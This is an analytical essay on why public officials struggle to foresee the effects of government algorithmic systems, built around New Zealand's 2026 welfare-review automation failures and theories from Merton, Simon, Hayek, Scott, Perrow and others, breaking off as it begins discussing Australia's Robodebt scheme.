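# Why public officials struggle to predict the effects of algorithmic systems

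## What officials must foresee when they approve an algorithmic system

Governments use algorithmic systems to pay benefits, grade exams, look for fraud and advise judges. An algorithmic system consists of software that makes or shapes decisions using fixed rules or patterns learned from data, and the staff, data and procedures around that software. Before a system goes into full use, officials commit themselves to forecasts of how often it will be right, how much labour it will save and whom it might harm. Those forecasts can be badly wrong even when the software works exactly as designed, as New Zealand's welfare ministry found in 2026.

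The Social Security (Mandatory Reviews) Amendment Act 2025, in force since 2 March 2026, requires the Ministry of Social Development (MSD) to check at least once every 52 weeks whether people on certain payments still qualify and receive the right amount. The reviews cover about 330,000 people a year, including recipients of the disability allowance and the accommodation supplement. According to the explanatory note in New Zealand Legislation's *Social Security (Mandatory Reviews) Amendment Bill*, parts of the work were to be automated "to reduce the impact on MSD's frontline staff". Within months, those staff were so far behind in processing returned forms that payments stopped for people who had done what the ministry asked. More than 16,000 pensioners also lost a winter energy payment by mistake.

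### What the ministry automated

The Ministry of Social Development's *Regulatory Impact Statement* (2025), an analysis for ministers dated January 2025, sets out the division of labour. The ministry's disclosure statement to Parliament that May, *Social Security (Mandatory Reviews) Amendment Bill* (2025), sets it out again.

| Step | Who or what acts |
|---|---|
| Notice to the client, at least 20 working days before the review date | Software |
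| Client confirms that the ministry's information is correct | Software renews the payment at the same rate (for the emergency benefit, a staff member does) |
| Client reports a change or an error | A staff member decides, and may ask for more information |
| Client does not supply the required information by the deadline | Software suspends the payment |
| Still nothing eight weeks later | Software cancels the payment (after two years for one class of pensioner) |
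| Client disputes an automated decision | A staff member reviews it |

All of this is rule-based, meaning that a programmer writes the conditions in advance and anyone who can read them can work out what the software will do with a given file. *Modernising our processes* (2026), a page from Work and Income, the ministry's benefits service, defines such decisions as ones that apply "clear, set criteria" and need no discretion, and distinguishes them from generative AI.

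Levy, Chasalow and Riley (2021) explain in *Algorithms and Decision-Making in the Public Sector* that learned systems involve two algorithms. A training procedure finds a pattern linking inputs to an outcome in past data, and the resulting model applies that pattern to new cases. Nobody writes the pattern down as a rule, so officials have to judge the system largely by its error rate on cases whose outcome they already know, and they have a harder time explaining any single decision than they would with written rules.

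A rule-based system should be among the easiest to forecast. This one was easy to forecast in one respect, because a careful reader could have found the loss of the winter payment in the bill.

### Five forecasts in one approval

An official who approves an algorithmic system makes five forecasts, whether or not anyone writes them down: the output will be right in individual cases, staff will use it as the plan assumes, the people affected will respond as expected, the system will fit with the other systems and rules around it, and oversight will catch anything that goes wrong.

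In each case, the software in effect had to determine whether a client had supplied the information by the deadline. A missing answer could mean that the client never replied or that the reply was waiting in a queue, and payments stopped automatically for people in both situations. The rule was therefore accurate only while the queue stayed short. A ministry manager, Shannon Soughtton, conceded that some payments had stopped "despite people providing the information we requested", according to News Wire's *Ministers told Parliament no benefits were cut* (2026). The ministry later found that the backlog had affected 2,460 people on a main benefit, with average arrears of NZ$390, and 11,990 people on supplementary assistance, with average arrears of NZ$140. The two groups overlap, and in some cases staff lifted the suspension before the next payment was due.

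The queue grew because clients did not respond as planned. Officials expected about one-third of those who replied to report a change in their circumstances, but around 80 per cent did, according to the Ministry of Social Development's *Findings of review into suspension of some payments* (2026). Only about 46 per cent of the forms came back online, although the plan had assumed that most would. Staff handle every reported change, so underestimating the share left them with more work than planned. If all 330,000 clients replied in a year, staff would have 110,000 files to handle at a one-third share and 264,000 at 80 per cent.

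The guess of one-third was plausible. RNZ, the public broadcaster, had reported in 2024 that nearly one in four beneficiaries might be getting the wrong level of support, a figure repeated in The Spinoff's *What's going on at the MSD?* But someone still has to read the form when a client reports a change that doesn't affect the payment. In its disclosure statement, the Ministry of Social Development expected the wider automation package to save NZ$158 million net over five years, because reviews would lead it to cancel or reduce some benefits. Apart from benefits cancelled when clients don't respond, these savings also require staff work, because they come from clients whose circumstances have changed, and the software cannot finish those files.

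Officials had to foresee what staff would do with the files that reached them. The ministry's impact statement includes an all-manual version of the reviews, which officials rejected partly because the extra work might stop staff from completing reviews on time. They expected automation to remove that problem, and it would have if most clients had ticked "no change".

The Public Service Association, the union that represents the staff, blames the government's job cuts. Its *MSD errors just the beginning as the impact of cuts is felt* (2026) puts the losses at more than 700 roles, almost a tenth of the ministry's workforce. A backlog can grow because more work arrives or because there is less capacity to do it, so the union and the ministry can both be right about its cause. Cuts to front-line staff do not explain the problem with the winter payment. The union also blames the speed at which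 Parliament passed the law, which is a more plausible explanation for that problem.

The problem with the winter payment came from how two rules interacted. Under section 310C of the bill, when a client misses the deadline, the ministry must suspend every benefit the client receives except those on a list. The list covers ordinary New Zealand superannuation, the veteran's pension, childcare assistance and several payments for children and young people, but not the Winter Energy Payment. A pensioner who failed to return a form about a disability allowance therefore kept the pension but lost the help with power bills. Officials had assumed that the reviews would not affect that payment. The drafters had considered the payment elsewhere in the bill, since another section refers to an existing provision on ending it.

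Other connections made things worse. A routine software patch stopped email alerts that should have told clients about new correspondence, and automatic warnings of suspension prompted more people to contact the ministry when staff were already behind. The winter payment is also automated, and the ministry told RNZ (2025) that processing it by hand would take 600 staff two months. One automated process cut off the other without a caseworker looking at each file.

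That left oversight to catch the problem. Winter payments began on 28 April. On 30 April a staff member asked why clients were losing them, and over the next three months more questions came from staff, clients and MPs' offices, according to Waatea News' *MSD KNEW WITHIN TWO DAYS*. Each time, the answer was that the system was working as the legislation required. Senior leaders did not learn the full extent of the problem until 13 August. Janet Green, a ministry manager, accepted in her internal review that the answer was "technically correct" but found that the queries should have made the ministry ask whether the law matched the policy, according to News Wire's AI-written article *Winter energy payment error was raised inside MSD in April* (2026).

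The ministry's own standard already required automated decisions to be lawful and to "align with policy intent", but the people who answered the queries checked only for lawfulness. Levy and colleagues recount a similar confusion at Stanford's medical centre, where staff blamed a "very complex algorithm" for offering Covid-19 vaccines to senior administrators ahead of front-line workers, although the software had applied the rules that decision-makers gave it.

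Parliament's scrutiny did no better. In August Marama Davidson, a Green MP, asked the prime minister, Christopher Luxon, whether he was confident that automated decisions and mandatory reviews had not led to wrongful cancellation of main benefits. He said yes. The following week another MP asked Louise Upston, the minister in charge, whether the process had wrongfully cut any main benefits. She answered "No", then "Possibly" to a follow-up about delays. Two days later the ministry confirmed that it had wrongly suspended some. *Another apology from Luxon after beneficiaries miss out* (Crimp, 2026) reports that Luxon apologised but stood by his answer as correct at the time. The answer may be literally true, since Davidson had asked about cancellation, which is a later step than suspension. Neither minister had a count of the people affected. The ministry's reporting could not produce one,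 so staff had to go through some 51,000 client records individually to find out who the backlog had harmed.

### Risk, uncertainty and knowledge that stays where it is

Officials explaining a failure like this often say that nobody could have known, which can mean several things. A common distinction, drawn by the economist Frank Knight in 1921, is between risk, where the odds are known, and uncertainty, where they are not. Public administration also needs a category for what somebody knows but the decision-maker does not.

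Some of the ministry's problem was risk, meaning uncertainty with odds that could be estimated from past records. People on Jobseeker Support already had to reapply regularly, and the ministry already reviewed one small class of pensioners every year. Records of that kind show how often clients report changes and how long a form takes to process. A manager can use them to estimate the odds for next year and hire enough staff to cover a bad month.

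The Ministry of Social Development had never reviewed the disability allowance or accommodation supplement for most pensioners who received them. Around 125,000 pensioners received one or both. In its impact statement, the ministry called the effect of reviews on these pensioners, and on its own services, "difficult to predict or quantify". The effect was uncertain in Knight's sense, but the ministry still went into the launch with a planning figure of one-third.

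Officials can often reduce this kind of uncertainty with little effort. The ministry already had discretionary powers to review clients, so it could have run a pilot, a limited use of the process on real cases, before asking for any new law. A random sample of 100 clients would have been enough to reveal the error, because the sampling error on a share near one-third is about nine percentage points either way at the 95 per cent level, and the estimate was off by more than 45 points. Yet officials said in the disclosure statement that no one had tested the bill's details to ensure that they were workable and complete, and cited high-level analysis and process modelling instead. A quality panel that examined the impact statement wanted data on staffing and consultation with users, but accepted that the timetable ruled consultation out. The bill went from introduction to royal assent in just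 over five weeks, but the reviews did not begin for another eight months.

A pilot run by the ministry in March would have exposed the workload error but missed the winter payment, which did not start until the end of April. To find the missing exemption, someone had to compare the list in section 310C with all the other payments a pensioner might receive, which requires reading rather than estimating probabilities.

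By 30 April a staff member had seen the effect and asked about it, but the people who needed this knowledge did not have it. On 29 May Parliament, again under urgency, passed a second law that widened the ministry's power to automate decisions. Upston forecast that it would reduce delays and errors, according to 1News' *Govt lauds new law allowing AI to make benefit decisions* (2026). The ministry's leaders did not understand the full winter payment problem until eleven weeks later. Friedrich Hayek, James Scott and theorists of complex systems give different reasons why a central office lacks such knowledge. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, people inside government gave warnings before the harm occurred.

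How officials classify a problem matters because the remedies differ. Spare staff help with risk and a pilot helps with uncertainty, but neither helps much when a caseworker's query already contains the answer. Then someone with the authority to stop the system has to hear the query and treat it as evidence about the rule rather than as one client's complaint.

### Running a system and regulating other people's

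The ministry ran the software, employed the staff and held the files, so when its forecast failed it could assign staff to the backlog and, eventually, open the records. Officials who regulate other organisations' systems have no such control. They have to predict how companies or agencies will behave under a rule, usually knowing less about the systems than the operators do, and they learn of errors late, from complaints or the operators' own reports.

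In New Zealand the two roles overlapped. The Privacy Commissioner, an outside regulator, supported the aims of the reviews and expected the ministry to follow its own standard for automated decisions, so that there would be human oversight where decisions might be inaccurate. Cabinet relied on the same standard, according to a Ministry of Social Development (2025) paper on the supporting regulations. The Treasury's regulatory analysts gave no independent opinion on the impact statement, and the panel that did assess it included members of the ministry. One submitter on an earlier bill had doubted that the standard would be an effective safeguard once automation extended to sanctions. The standard calls for regular monitoring and a compliance review at least every three years, but the winter payment problem lasted only about fifteen weeks.

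Regulators also have to decide what counts as a system, a difficulty that operators mostly avoid. New York City set up a task force in 2018 to recommend how the city should govern its automated decision systems. Levy and colleagues report that its members spent their first several months failing to agree on a definition, and at one point debated whether an Excel spreadsheet qualified. The city was reluctant to tell them which systems it was using, so they had to argue the question in the abstract.

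## What theories of bureaucracy and complexity say officials cannot know

In 1936 the American sociologist Robert Merton published *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*, a short paper on why deliberate acts have effects that the people behind them did not expect. Merton distrusted the obvious answer, ignorance, because it can be circular. Saying that planners would have foreseen a failure if they had known enough only means that they would have foreseen it if they had known enough to foresee it. To explain the failure, one has to identify the missing knowledge and say why the planners did not have it.

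Merton offered several reasons why people fail to foresee the consequences of their actions. Gathering knowledge takes time and energy that they need for other things, so they act without learning all they could. They make errors, often by assuming that a method that worked before will work again. They may want the immediate result so much that they never consider later ones, which Merton called the "imperious immediacy of interest", or they may hold values that make an act a duty whatever its consequences. Finally, a public prediction can change the events it predicts. Merton argued that Karl Marx's forecast that workers would grow poorer as wealth became concentrated encouraged workers to organise, which slowed the process.

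New Zealand's benefit reviews, which Parliament approved in just over five weeks, seem a fair example of immediate interest crowding out other considerations. But a list this broad can explain almost any failure. Later writers described individual mechanisms in enough detail that a case could be evidence against those explanations.

### Limited attention

Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), wrote out what full rationality would demand of a decision-maker. She has a set of alternatives, A, and a set of possible outcomes, S. She attaches a value V(s) to each outcome s, and for each alternative a she knows the probability P(s | a) that s will follow. She then picks the alternative with the largest expected value:

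EV(a) = Σ V(s) × P(s | a), summed over every outcome s that could follow from a.

The sum covers only the outcomes on her list. Simon remarked that the scheme has no room for "unanticipated consequences". If she has not thought of an outcome, she gives it no probability, and estimating the others more carefully will not help. New Zealand's officials had assumed that the reviews would not affect pensioners' Winter Energy Payment, so they never estimated the chance that pensioners would lose it.

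People cannot think through every outcome of a decision because the possibilities multiply too fast. Simon estimated that in the middle of a chess game, the next eight moves by each side allow about 10²⁴ legal sequences. By looking only for sequences that led to a clearly won position, he could cut the number worth examining to fewer than 100. People facing a hard choice similarly stop searching once they find an option that is good enough, which Simon called satisficing.

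In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), Simon used the term "bounded rationality" for decisions made with limited information, time and attention. He traced the limits to ignorance of the alternatives, uncertainty about outside events and inability to calculate consequences. A planner can respond by finding the best solution for a simplified world or an acceptable solution for a more realistic one, and Simon thought neither approach was better in general. The process modelling that New Zealand's ministry relied on is an example of the first approach. The accuracy of its results depended on its simplifying assumptions, which included a guess that one client in three would report a change.

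Organisations also cope by dividing the work among specialists and giving each a subgoal that someone can measure. As a side effect, specialists tend to see problems in terms of their own subgoals. Simon had seen this in 1934–35, when he studied Milwaukee's playgrounds, which the school board and the public works department ran jointly. The heads of the two agencies agreed on the programme's purpose but constantly argued over whether to spend money on maintenance or play supervision. One saw a playground as a green space in a crowded city, while the other saw it as a place where children played with adult help. Nobody had a common measure for comparing the two. In a later experiment, Simon and a colleague gave business executives the same written case and asked what the company's main problem was. Sales and accounting executives mostly saw a sales problem, while manufacturing executives saw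 a problem of internal organisation.

The staff who answered early queries about New Zealand's winter payment did much the same when they checked only whether the software followed the law.

### Knowledge that stays local

Simon's official has too much to think about, whereas Friedrich Hayek, an Austrian-born economist who opposed central planning, was concerned with knowledge that never reaches officials. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued that no single mind ever has all the relevant information about people's preferences and the available means, because it exists only as scattered and often contradictory pieces held by separate people. If a planner did have all of it, the rest would be a problem of pure logic.

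Hayek accepted that a well-chosen panel of experts at the centre might have the best scientific knowledge, by which he meant knowledge of general rules. He contrasted this with knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as knowing that a machine is standing idle or that a steamer is about to sail half-empty. He argued that this second kind is lost when a central office compiles statistics, because the office has to treat as identical things that differ in location, quality and other particulars. A decision may depend on those differences, so the planner has to leave some decisions to the "man on the spot".

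But that person knows little about anything beyond his own surroundings. Hayek argued that in a market, prices give such a person the information he needs. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and thousands of users use less of it without knowing whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal.

Hayek's argument applies to government in a weaker form. Front-line staff will often notice a fault first, but a benefits office has no quick signal, like a price, that would make others act on it. A caseworker who sees a payment stop for no good reason can report it only by describing it to someone who has time to read about it. Hayek's solution of relying on market prices does not apply, because disability allowances are not bought and sold.

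James Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998) describes how early states, which knew very little about their subjects' wealth, land or even identity, tried to make society legible. This meant simplifying people and places until a central office could record and manage them. Officials introduced permanent surnames, standard weights and measures, and maps of land ownership for tax purposes. Scott compares these simplifications to abridged maps, which show only what interests the official. Governments can also give them legal force. Once a land register is legally binding, people own what it lists, and older arrangements that did not fit its categories lose their standing.

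Scott's main example is forestry in eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony. State foresters saw a forest as a quantity of saleable timber. Their figures omitted the fodder, medicines, bedding and grazing that local people took from it, and nearly all its other plants and animals. The foresters then replaced mixed woodland with rows of a single species to match their figures. The first planting did very well, but production fell by 20 to 30 per cent in the second, according to *Seeing Like a State Means Missing What Matters*, a set of notes on Scott's book. The notes also describe France's tax on doors and windows, which spared officials the work of measuring houses. Householders responded by building with fewer openings.

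Every plan simplifies, and Scott argues that a simplified plan can fail because formal rules depend on informal practices that nobody wrote down. In a work-to-rule strike, for example, employees nearly halt production merely by following the rulebook exactly. The rulebook leaves out know-how that comes only from experience, which Scott calls by the Greek word mētis and which overlaps with what others call tacit knowledge. A scheme works badly if planners ignore these practices and may stop working if they suppress them.

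Scott acknowledges that legibility makes public health measures and relief for the poor possible. He argues that full-scale disasters such as forced collectivisation also require planners with excessive confidence in rational design, an authoritarian state, and a society too weak to resist. New Zealand has courts, unions and opposition MPs, so only his milder claim, that official categories leave out things that matter, applies there. For example, the ministry's software had no category for a form waiting in a queue.

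Scott also rejects Hayek's conclusion. He argues that markets also simplify, because a price reduces quality to a quantity. On that view, a contractor that replaces a ministry would also miss details, though different ones.

### From caseworkers to software designers

Hayek and Scott both value the people closest to the case, and the American political scientist Michael Lipsky studied how those people work. His *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) describes how police officers, teachers and welfare workers have more clients than they can serve properly and rules that never quite fit. They develop routines to get through the work, and these routines add up to the policy that the public experiences, so a minister who knows the rules thoroughly may still not know what the policy is. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, quote Lipsky's conclusion that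 policy is really made "in the crowded offices and daily encounters of street-level workers".

Bovens and Zouridis, two Dutch scholars of public administration, then asked what happens to this front-line discretion when computers arrive. Their best example is the Dutch system of student grants. Officials once decided personally whether an applicant was gifted and poor enough for a grant, and how much to pay. They knew many of the students and sometimes phoned to ask how they were doing. They could also be arbitrary. Some gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and a head of department who saw a student arrive by car decided that anyone with a car could pay for his own education.

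The department began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store files and print decisions. As the machines took over more steps, staff had to turn more of their judgements into formal criteria. Bovens and Zouridis call the intermediate stage a screen-level bureaucracy, where officials still deal with clients but work through templates and decision trees. In a system-level bureaucracy, most caseworkers are gone, and the key people are the system analysts and software designers.

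When an automated system replaces caseworkers' judgment, discretion moves to its designers, who must decide what counts as income, or as a reply, before seeing any cases. Applicants gain consistency but lose an official who might notice that a case is odd. Mistakes should also become more uniform. Caseworkers' mistakes vary because the next caseworker may decide differently, whereas a designer's mistake affects every client of the same type.

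New Zealand's reviews had features of both stages. The missing exemption for the winter payment affected one type of client all at once, as one would expect at the system level. The backlog arose in the work that staff still did by hand. Where software only advises, as with risk scores for judges, Lipsky's older point applies fully, because the result depends on what the staff do with the advice.

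### When the parts do not reveal the whole

All these accounts concern people who lack information that someone else has or could get. Complexity theorists, by contrast, argue that officials might know every component of a system and still be unable to predict how it will behave.

Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, gave the definition of a complex system that many still use. Such a system has many parts that interact in ways that are not simple, so even someone who knows every part and the rules of their interaction will find it hard to work out how the whole behaves. Simon meant this as a practical difficulty and did not think that anything mysterious entered the system from outside its parts.

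Simon also thought that most complex systems have a structure that makes them manageable, and he explained it with a story about two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora. Each builds watches of 1,000 parts and puts down the work whenever the telephone rings. Tempus's unfinished watch falls to pieces every time. Hora first builds stable units of ten parts, then joins ten of those into a larger unit, and continues until the watch is complete, so he loses only the unit he is working on when interrupted. If the chance of an interruption while adding any one part is 1 in 100, Tempus completes about 44 watches in every million attempts, while Hora completes about nine in ten of the units he starts. Allowing for the number of units Hora must build and the work lost at each interruption, Simon calculated that Tempus needs about 4,000 times as long per watch as Hora.

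Systems that last should therefore tend to consist of stable units. Athenarium's *Stacking dolls, hierarchies, and complex systems* quotes a later definition by Mie Augier and Simon, in which a system is "nearly decomposable" if interaction is much denser and faster within its components than between them. When forecasting, an official can study one benefit and ignore the others as long as the links between them are weak. In New Zealand, a form about a disability allowance could stop a payment for heating, so the links were stronger than the officials had supposed.

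*Simon on complexity* (2013) objects that Simon kept to the idea of near decomposability into the 1990s and never took up the theory of complex adaptive systems, in which the parts change their behaviour in response to one another. Clients, employers and software companies all adapt in this way, so near decomposability may describe a ministry less well a year after it launches a system than on the day of the launch.

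Charles Perrow, an American sociologist, gave a more specific account of how connected systems fail in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve had stuck open, but an indicator light showed only that the signal to close it had been sent, so the operators thought it was shut. Perrow identified two properties that make such accidents likely. Interactive complexity means that small faults can combine in sequences that nobody planned and that operators cannot readily understand. Tight coupling means that parts connect so directly that a fault spreads before anyone can step in. Perrow argued that serious accidents are "normal" in systems with both properties, meaning that they are inherent in the design, not that they are frequent. Extra safety devices may not help, since each one adds parts that can interact.

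Perrow classed universities and welfare agencies as complex but loosely coupled, meaning that they fail in unexpected ways but staff have time to notice and improvise. Automation can remove that slack, as it did when one automated process in New Zealand stopped a payment that another was making. The coupling between the processes explains why the payments stopped, but not why nobody restarted them for some fifteen weeks after a staff member first asked about the loss.

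Perrow's critics include Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini, who described aircraft carriers and air traffic control in *Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (1991). These systems have few serious accidents despite being complex and tightly coupled. Their crews train constantly, and junior members can stop an operation. If La Porte and Consolini are right, complexity and tight coupling make failure more likely but not certain, and the authority of people on the spot matters more than Perrow allowed.

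In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) apply a broader list of properties to AI: nonlinear growth, emergence, feedback loops, cascades and tail risks. They use these properties to argue for early and adaptable regulation.

Nonlinearity means that effects are out of proportion to their causes, which can surprise the manager of an ordinary queue. In the standard textbook model of a single queue with random arrivals and handling times, the average time a file spends in the office is the average handling time divided by (1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of staff capacity that incoming work uses. At 80 per cent of capacity, a file that needs an hour of work spends an average of five hours in the office. At 90 per cent it spends ten, and at 95 per cent twenty. At 100 per cent the queue grows without limit. New Zealand's ministry got 2.4 times the share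 of reported changes it had planned for. If an office had expected those files to fill half its staff's time, they would have needed 120 per cent of it.

Emergence is behaviour that a whole system displays but its parts do not. Kolt and colleagues illustrate it with large AI models. As developers add data and computing power, a model's average error in predicting text falls along a smooth curve, but the tasks it can perform are much harder to predict. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, resembled its predecessors in structure but could learn a new task from a few examples. Experts have also underestimated AI models. The mathematician Terence Tao expected the problems in a test called FrontierMath to "resist AIs for several years at least", but OpenAI's o3 model then solved over 25 per cent of them, up from 2 per cent for earlier models.

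Some of these jumps come from the scoring. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that tests which mark an answer simply right or wrong can make steady progress look sudden. If a model's accuracy on each digit of a ten-digit answer rises from 80 to 95 per cent, the share of answers with every digit right rises from 11 to 60 per cent. A regulator who tracked accuracy on each digit would see the change coming. But the public receives whole answers, and someone would have to think of tracking the digits in advance.

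A cascade occurs when a fault in one part spreads to others, as when a power cut takes down the internet connections that help run the power grid. Kolt and colleagues see the same danger in general-purpose models, because one defect can appear in every product built on the model. Failures that look independent are then correlated, which produces tail risks, rare events whose damage far exceeds anything in past records. An official who estimates next year's losses from the average of the last ten years has little protection against such events. The argument is persuasive about what connected systems can do, but Kolt and colleagues rely heavily on analogies with power grids, markets and epidemics, and officials cannot use an analogy to estimate how likely a cascade is in a particular agency.

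Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, makes the same criticism of regulators. Risk-based AI rules assign systems to categories in advance and set obligations for each category. Paz argues that this treats risk as a fixed attribute of a system, even though companies respond to the categories. They may split a product to keep it under a threshold or shift the risk to their customers, so compliance rises while the harm occurs elsewhere. Paz concludes that better risk assessment cannot solve the problem.

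That conclusion goes further than the argument supports. Total harm may fall even if some of it moves to neighbouring products, and a regulator could check this by measuring harm in those products before and after the rule takes effect. Paz also recommends simulating how companies might respond, which would be of little use if officials could foresee none of the responses.

### Predictions that change their own results

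In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and colleagues set out a general mathematical theory of Merton's last item, the prediction that alters events. Bovens and Zouridis mention an example in passing. Hayek had warned that officials with wide discretion would lead welfare states into serfdom, and legal controls on officials have so far prevented this.

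Developers usually choose a model's settings, θ, to make its average error as small as possible on cases like those in past records. If Z is a case together with its outcome, ℓ measures the error, and D is the population from which cases come, they minimise

R(θ) = E[ ℓ(Z; θ) ], with Z drawn from D.

When people act on the predictions, the population depends on the model. The quantity that matters is then the performative risk:

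PR(θ) = E[ ℓ(Z; θ) ], with Z drawn from D(θ).

Suppose a benefits office forecasts the share of clients who will return a form late, and sends more reminders when the forecast is higher. With no reminders, 30 per cent are late. Each percentage point in the forecast leads to enough reminders to cut lateness by half a point, so the actual share is 30 minus half the forecast. The office first forecasts 30 per cent from its old records. It sends reminders, and only 15 per cent are late. It then lowers the forecast to 15 per cent and sends fewer reminders, and 22.5 per cent are late. The next result is 18.75 per cent. As the office keeps updating, the figures settle at 20 per cent, where the forecast produces the lateness it predicts. Perdomo and colleagues call such a point performatively stable.

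Repeated updating works here because lateness responds only mildly to the forecast. If each extra point in the forecast cut lateness by a point and a half, every update would overshoot by more than the last. The stable forecast of 20 per cent does not have the smallest error, however. Its average squared error per client is 0.160, compared with 0.149 for a forecast of 27.5 per cent. The higher forecast is too high, since only about 16 per cent of clients are then late, but it leads to extra reminders, which make lateness rarer and individual cases easier to predict.

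Predictions can also be self-confirming. Suppose an office would record errors in 10 per cent of a group's claims without a forecast, but investigates the group harder when the forecast is higher, and so records an extra half a percentage point for each point forecast. If the office keeps updating the forecast to match its records, the forecast will climb to 20 per cent and stay there. It will then match the records exactly, although half of the recorded rate comes from the extra investigation.

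Kolt and colleagues give the example of algorithms that predict house prices and influence the prices they later learn from. If nobody has used a model, officials cannot find D(θ), the distribution of data that results from its use, in past records. A pilot can supply some of this data, but only if it is large enough for people to react, and a handful of house valuations will not change market prices.

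### Telling the accounts apart

The accounts imply different evidence, so a real failure can support one and count against another.

| Account | What officials lack | What a case should show | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate interest | A reason to look beyond the first result | A deadline or savings target displaces cheap checks | Officials ran the checks and still missed the problem |
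| Bounded rationality | Attention to list and work through the consequences | The answer was in papers that officials already held, and each unit checked only its own part | Officials discussed the outcome and accepted it |
| Dispersed knowledge | Particulars known to staff, clients or companies | People outside the centre notice first, while central figures look normal | Central figures showed the problem before launch |
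| Legibility | Whatever the official categories omit | Errors cluster among people who fit the categories badly | Errors fall evenly on everyone |
| Front-line discretion | How staff will use a rule or output | Results differ between offices or judges using the same software | Staff everywhere follow the output |
| Discretion moved to designers | Exceptions that the designers did not imagine | One mistake affects every client of a type | Mistakes scatter among similar clients |
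| Interactive complexity and tight coupling | Which small faults will combine, and time to intervene | Parts that each work as specified fail together, and fast | A single broken part explains the failure, or staff had weeks to stop it |
| Other properties of complex systems | How the whole behaves at full scale | Small tests give little warning of a large effect | Results at full scale match the pilot |
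| Performative prediction | Data on behaviour once people respond to the system | Outcomes shift after launch in response to the predictions | Outcomes shift for an unrelated reason, such as a recording error |

A case can fall under several rows. In New Zealand, the missing exemption best fits bounded rationality, because the answer was in the bill. The workload error looks more like immediate interest, because officials had time to run a pilot but did not.

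### Would more data and computing help?

Faster computers don't answer Hayek's argument, because they can solve a planner's equations but can't supply the data. Hayek granted in his opening paragraph that the problem would be one of logic if somebody had the data. The Polish economist Oskar Lange's reply, in *The Computer and the Market* (1967), addressed only the logic. He suggested that a planner could put the economy's equations into a computer and have the solution in less than a second.

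A more serious version of the objection is that governments now have more detailed data than Hayek assumed. He expected a central office to work from statistics that lump unlike things together, but a modern ministry holds a separate file on each person, and a machine-learning model can use hundreds of details from every file. This weakens his argument, because some knowledge that once stayed in local offices now reaches the centre every night.

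How far Hayek's argument applies depends on what officials want to forecast. To plan its staffing, New Zealand's ministry needed to know what share of clients would report a change. That share is a statistic, so the ministry cannot use Hayek's argument to excuse getting it wrong. The argument does apply to deciding whether a particular pensioner still qualifies, because her circumstances may have changed last week and only she would know. The ministry sent out the forms because its files did not contain this information.

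More data will not recover what nobody thought to record, or know-how that staff cannot put into words. Even a large set of past records is a poor guide when people change their behaviour in response to the new system. The problem has therefore shrunk since 1945 mostly for averages, and much less for individual cases and for behaviour under rules that do not yet exist.

### Why simple software also fails

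Officials can struggle to predict the effects of even simple algorithmic systems, so complexity is not the only cause. New Zealand's rule-based software was about as simple as such systems get, and its effects still surprised officials.

The usual reply is that the complexity lies outside the code, where even simple software can interact in complicated ways with staff, data and procedures. In New Zealand, the harm from the backlog depended on how long the queue was, and nothing in the code determined that.

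This reply is sound but easy to abuse. After any failure, one can find enough staff, clients and linked rules to call the system complex, and then the theory explains everything, which was Merton's objection to ignorance as an explanation. Under Simon's definition, complexity explains a failure only if someone who knew the parts would have had great difficulty inferring the result. Officials could have inferred the result of the winter payment by comparing two lists, and the backlog by multiplying, so complexity theory adds little to the explanation of either ordinary oversight.

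The objection therefore refutes the claim that complexity explains all such failures. It does not apply to cases where many parties respond to one another quickly, but it is a reason for officials to try the simple explanations first.

### When not knowing is useful

Researchers who study strategic ignorance suspect that officials sometimes prefer not to know more, whereas the accounts so far assume that they want to. *The Logic of Strategic Ignorance* (2012), by the sociologist Linsey McGoey, describes how people in organisations use what they do not know to secure resources, deny liability after a crisis and keep their authority as experts. For example, an official who never saw a warning can truthfully deny having ignored it. If this is common, saying that officials "cannot know" something gives them an excuse.

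Laboratory evidence shows that the motive exists. In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007), Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang let people choose between taking $6 while a stranger received $1 and taking $5 while the stranger also received $5. About three-quarters chose the equal split. In another version, the screen hid the stranger's payment, which might or might not conflict with the chooser's interest. Participants could reveal it by clicking a button at no cost, but about 44 per cent did not, and selfish choices became more common. The sums were small and the participants were not officials, so the experiment does not show how often ministries do the same.

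Organisations also overlook things unintentionally. Milwaukee's administrators had nothing to hide, but each saw only half of a playground. Real limits on knowledge also make strategic ignorance possible, because "nobody could have known" works as an excuse only if it is sometimes true.

Investigators can often tell from the evidence whether officials' ignorance was strategic. It looks strategic when officials had an easy way to find out but didn't use it, stood to lose from the answer, and knew roughly what the answer might be. New Zealand's ministry could have run a pilot, which meets the first condition, but haste would explain the missing pilot just as well as avoidance would. An email showing that a manager refused a pilot for fear of the result would settle the question.

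## Robodebt: an Australian debt scheme whose failure was foreseen inside government

In 2015, Australia's Department of Human Services piloted the debt scheme that the press later named Robodebt, whereas New Zealand's welfare ministry never piloted its benefit reviews. That November, an official at the Australian department noted in an email that a general manager had said a brief on the pilot's results would not go to the head of the department.

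The Department of Human Services used Robodebt until 2019 to recover supposed overpayments of benefits. Its software compared the earnings people had reported while on benefit with the earnings their employers had reported to the tax office, and the department asked people to explain any difference. If they did not, the department calculated a debt by a method that often gave wrong answers and did not comply with the law. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, found that officials had evidence of both defects before the scheme began.

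The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits through its Centrelink offices, devised and ran the scheme. A separate department, Social Services, was responsible for benefits policy and legal advice.

### How income averaging creates a debt

Under the Social Security Act 1991, a person's benefit depends on what they earn in each fortnight. Employers reported pay to the tax office only once a year, so Human Services used income averaging. It divided the reported pay evenly among the fortnights in a period and treated the result as what the person earned in each one.

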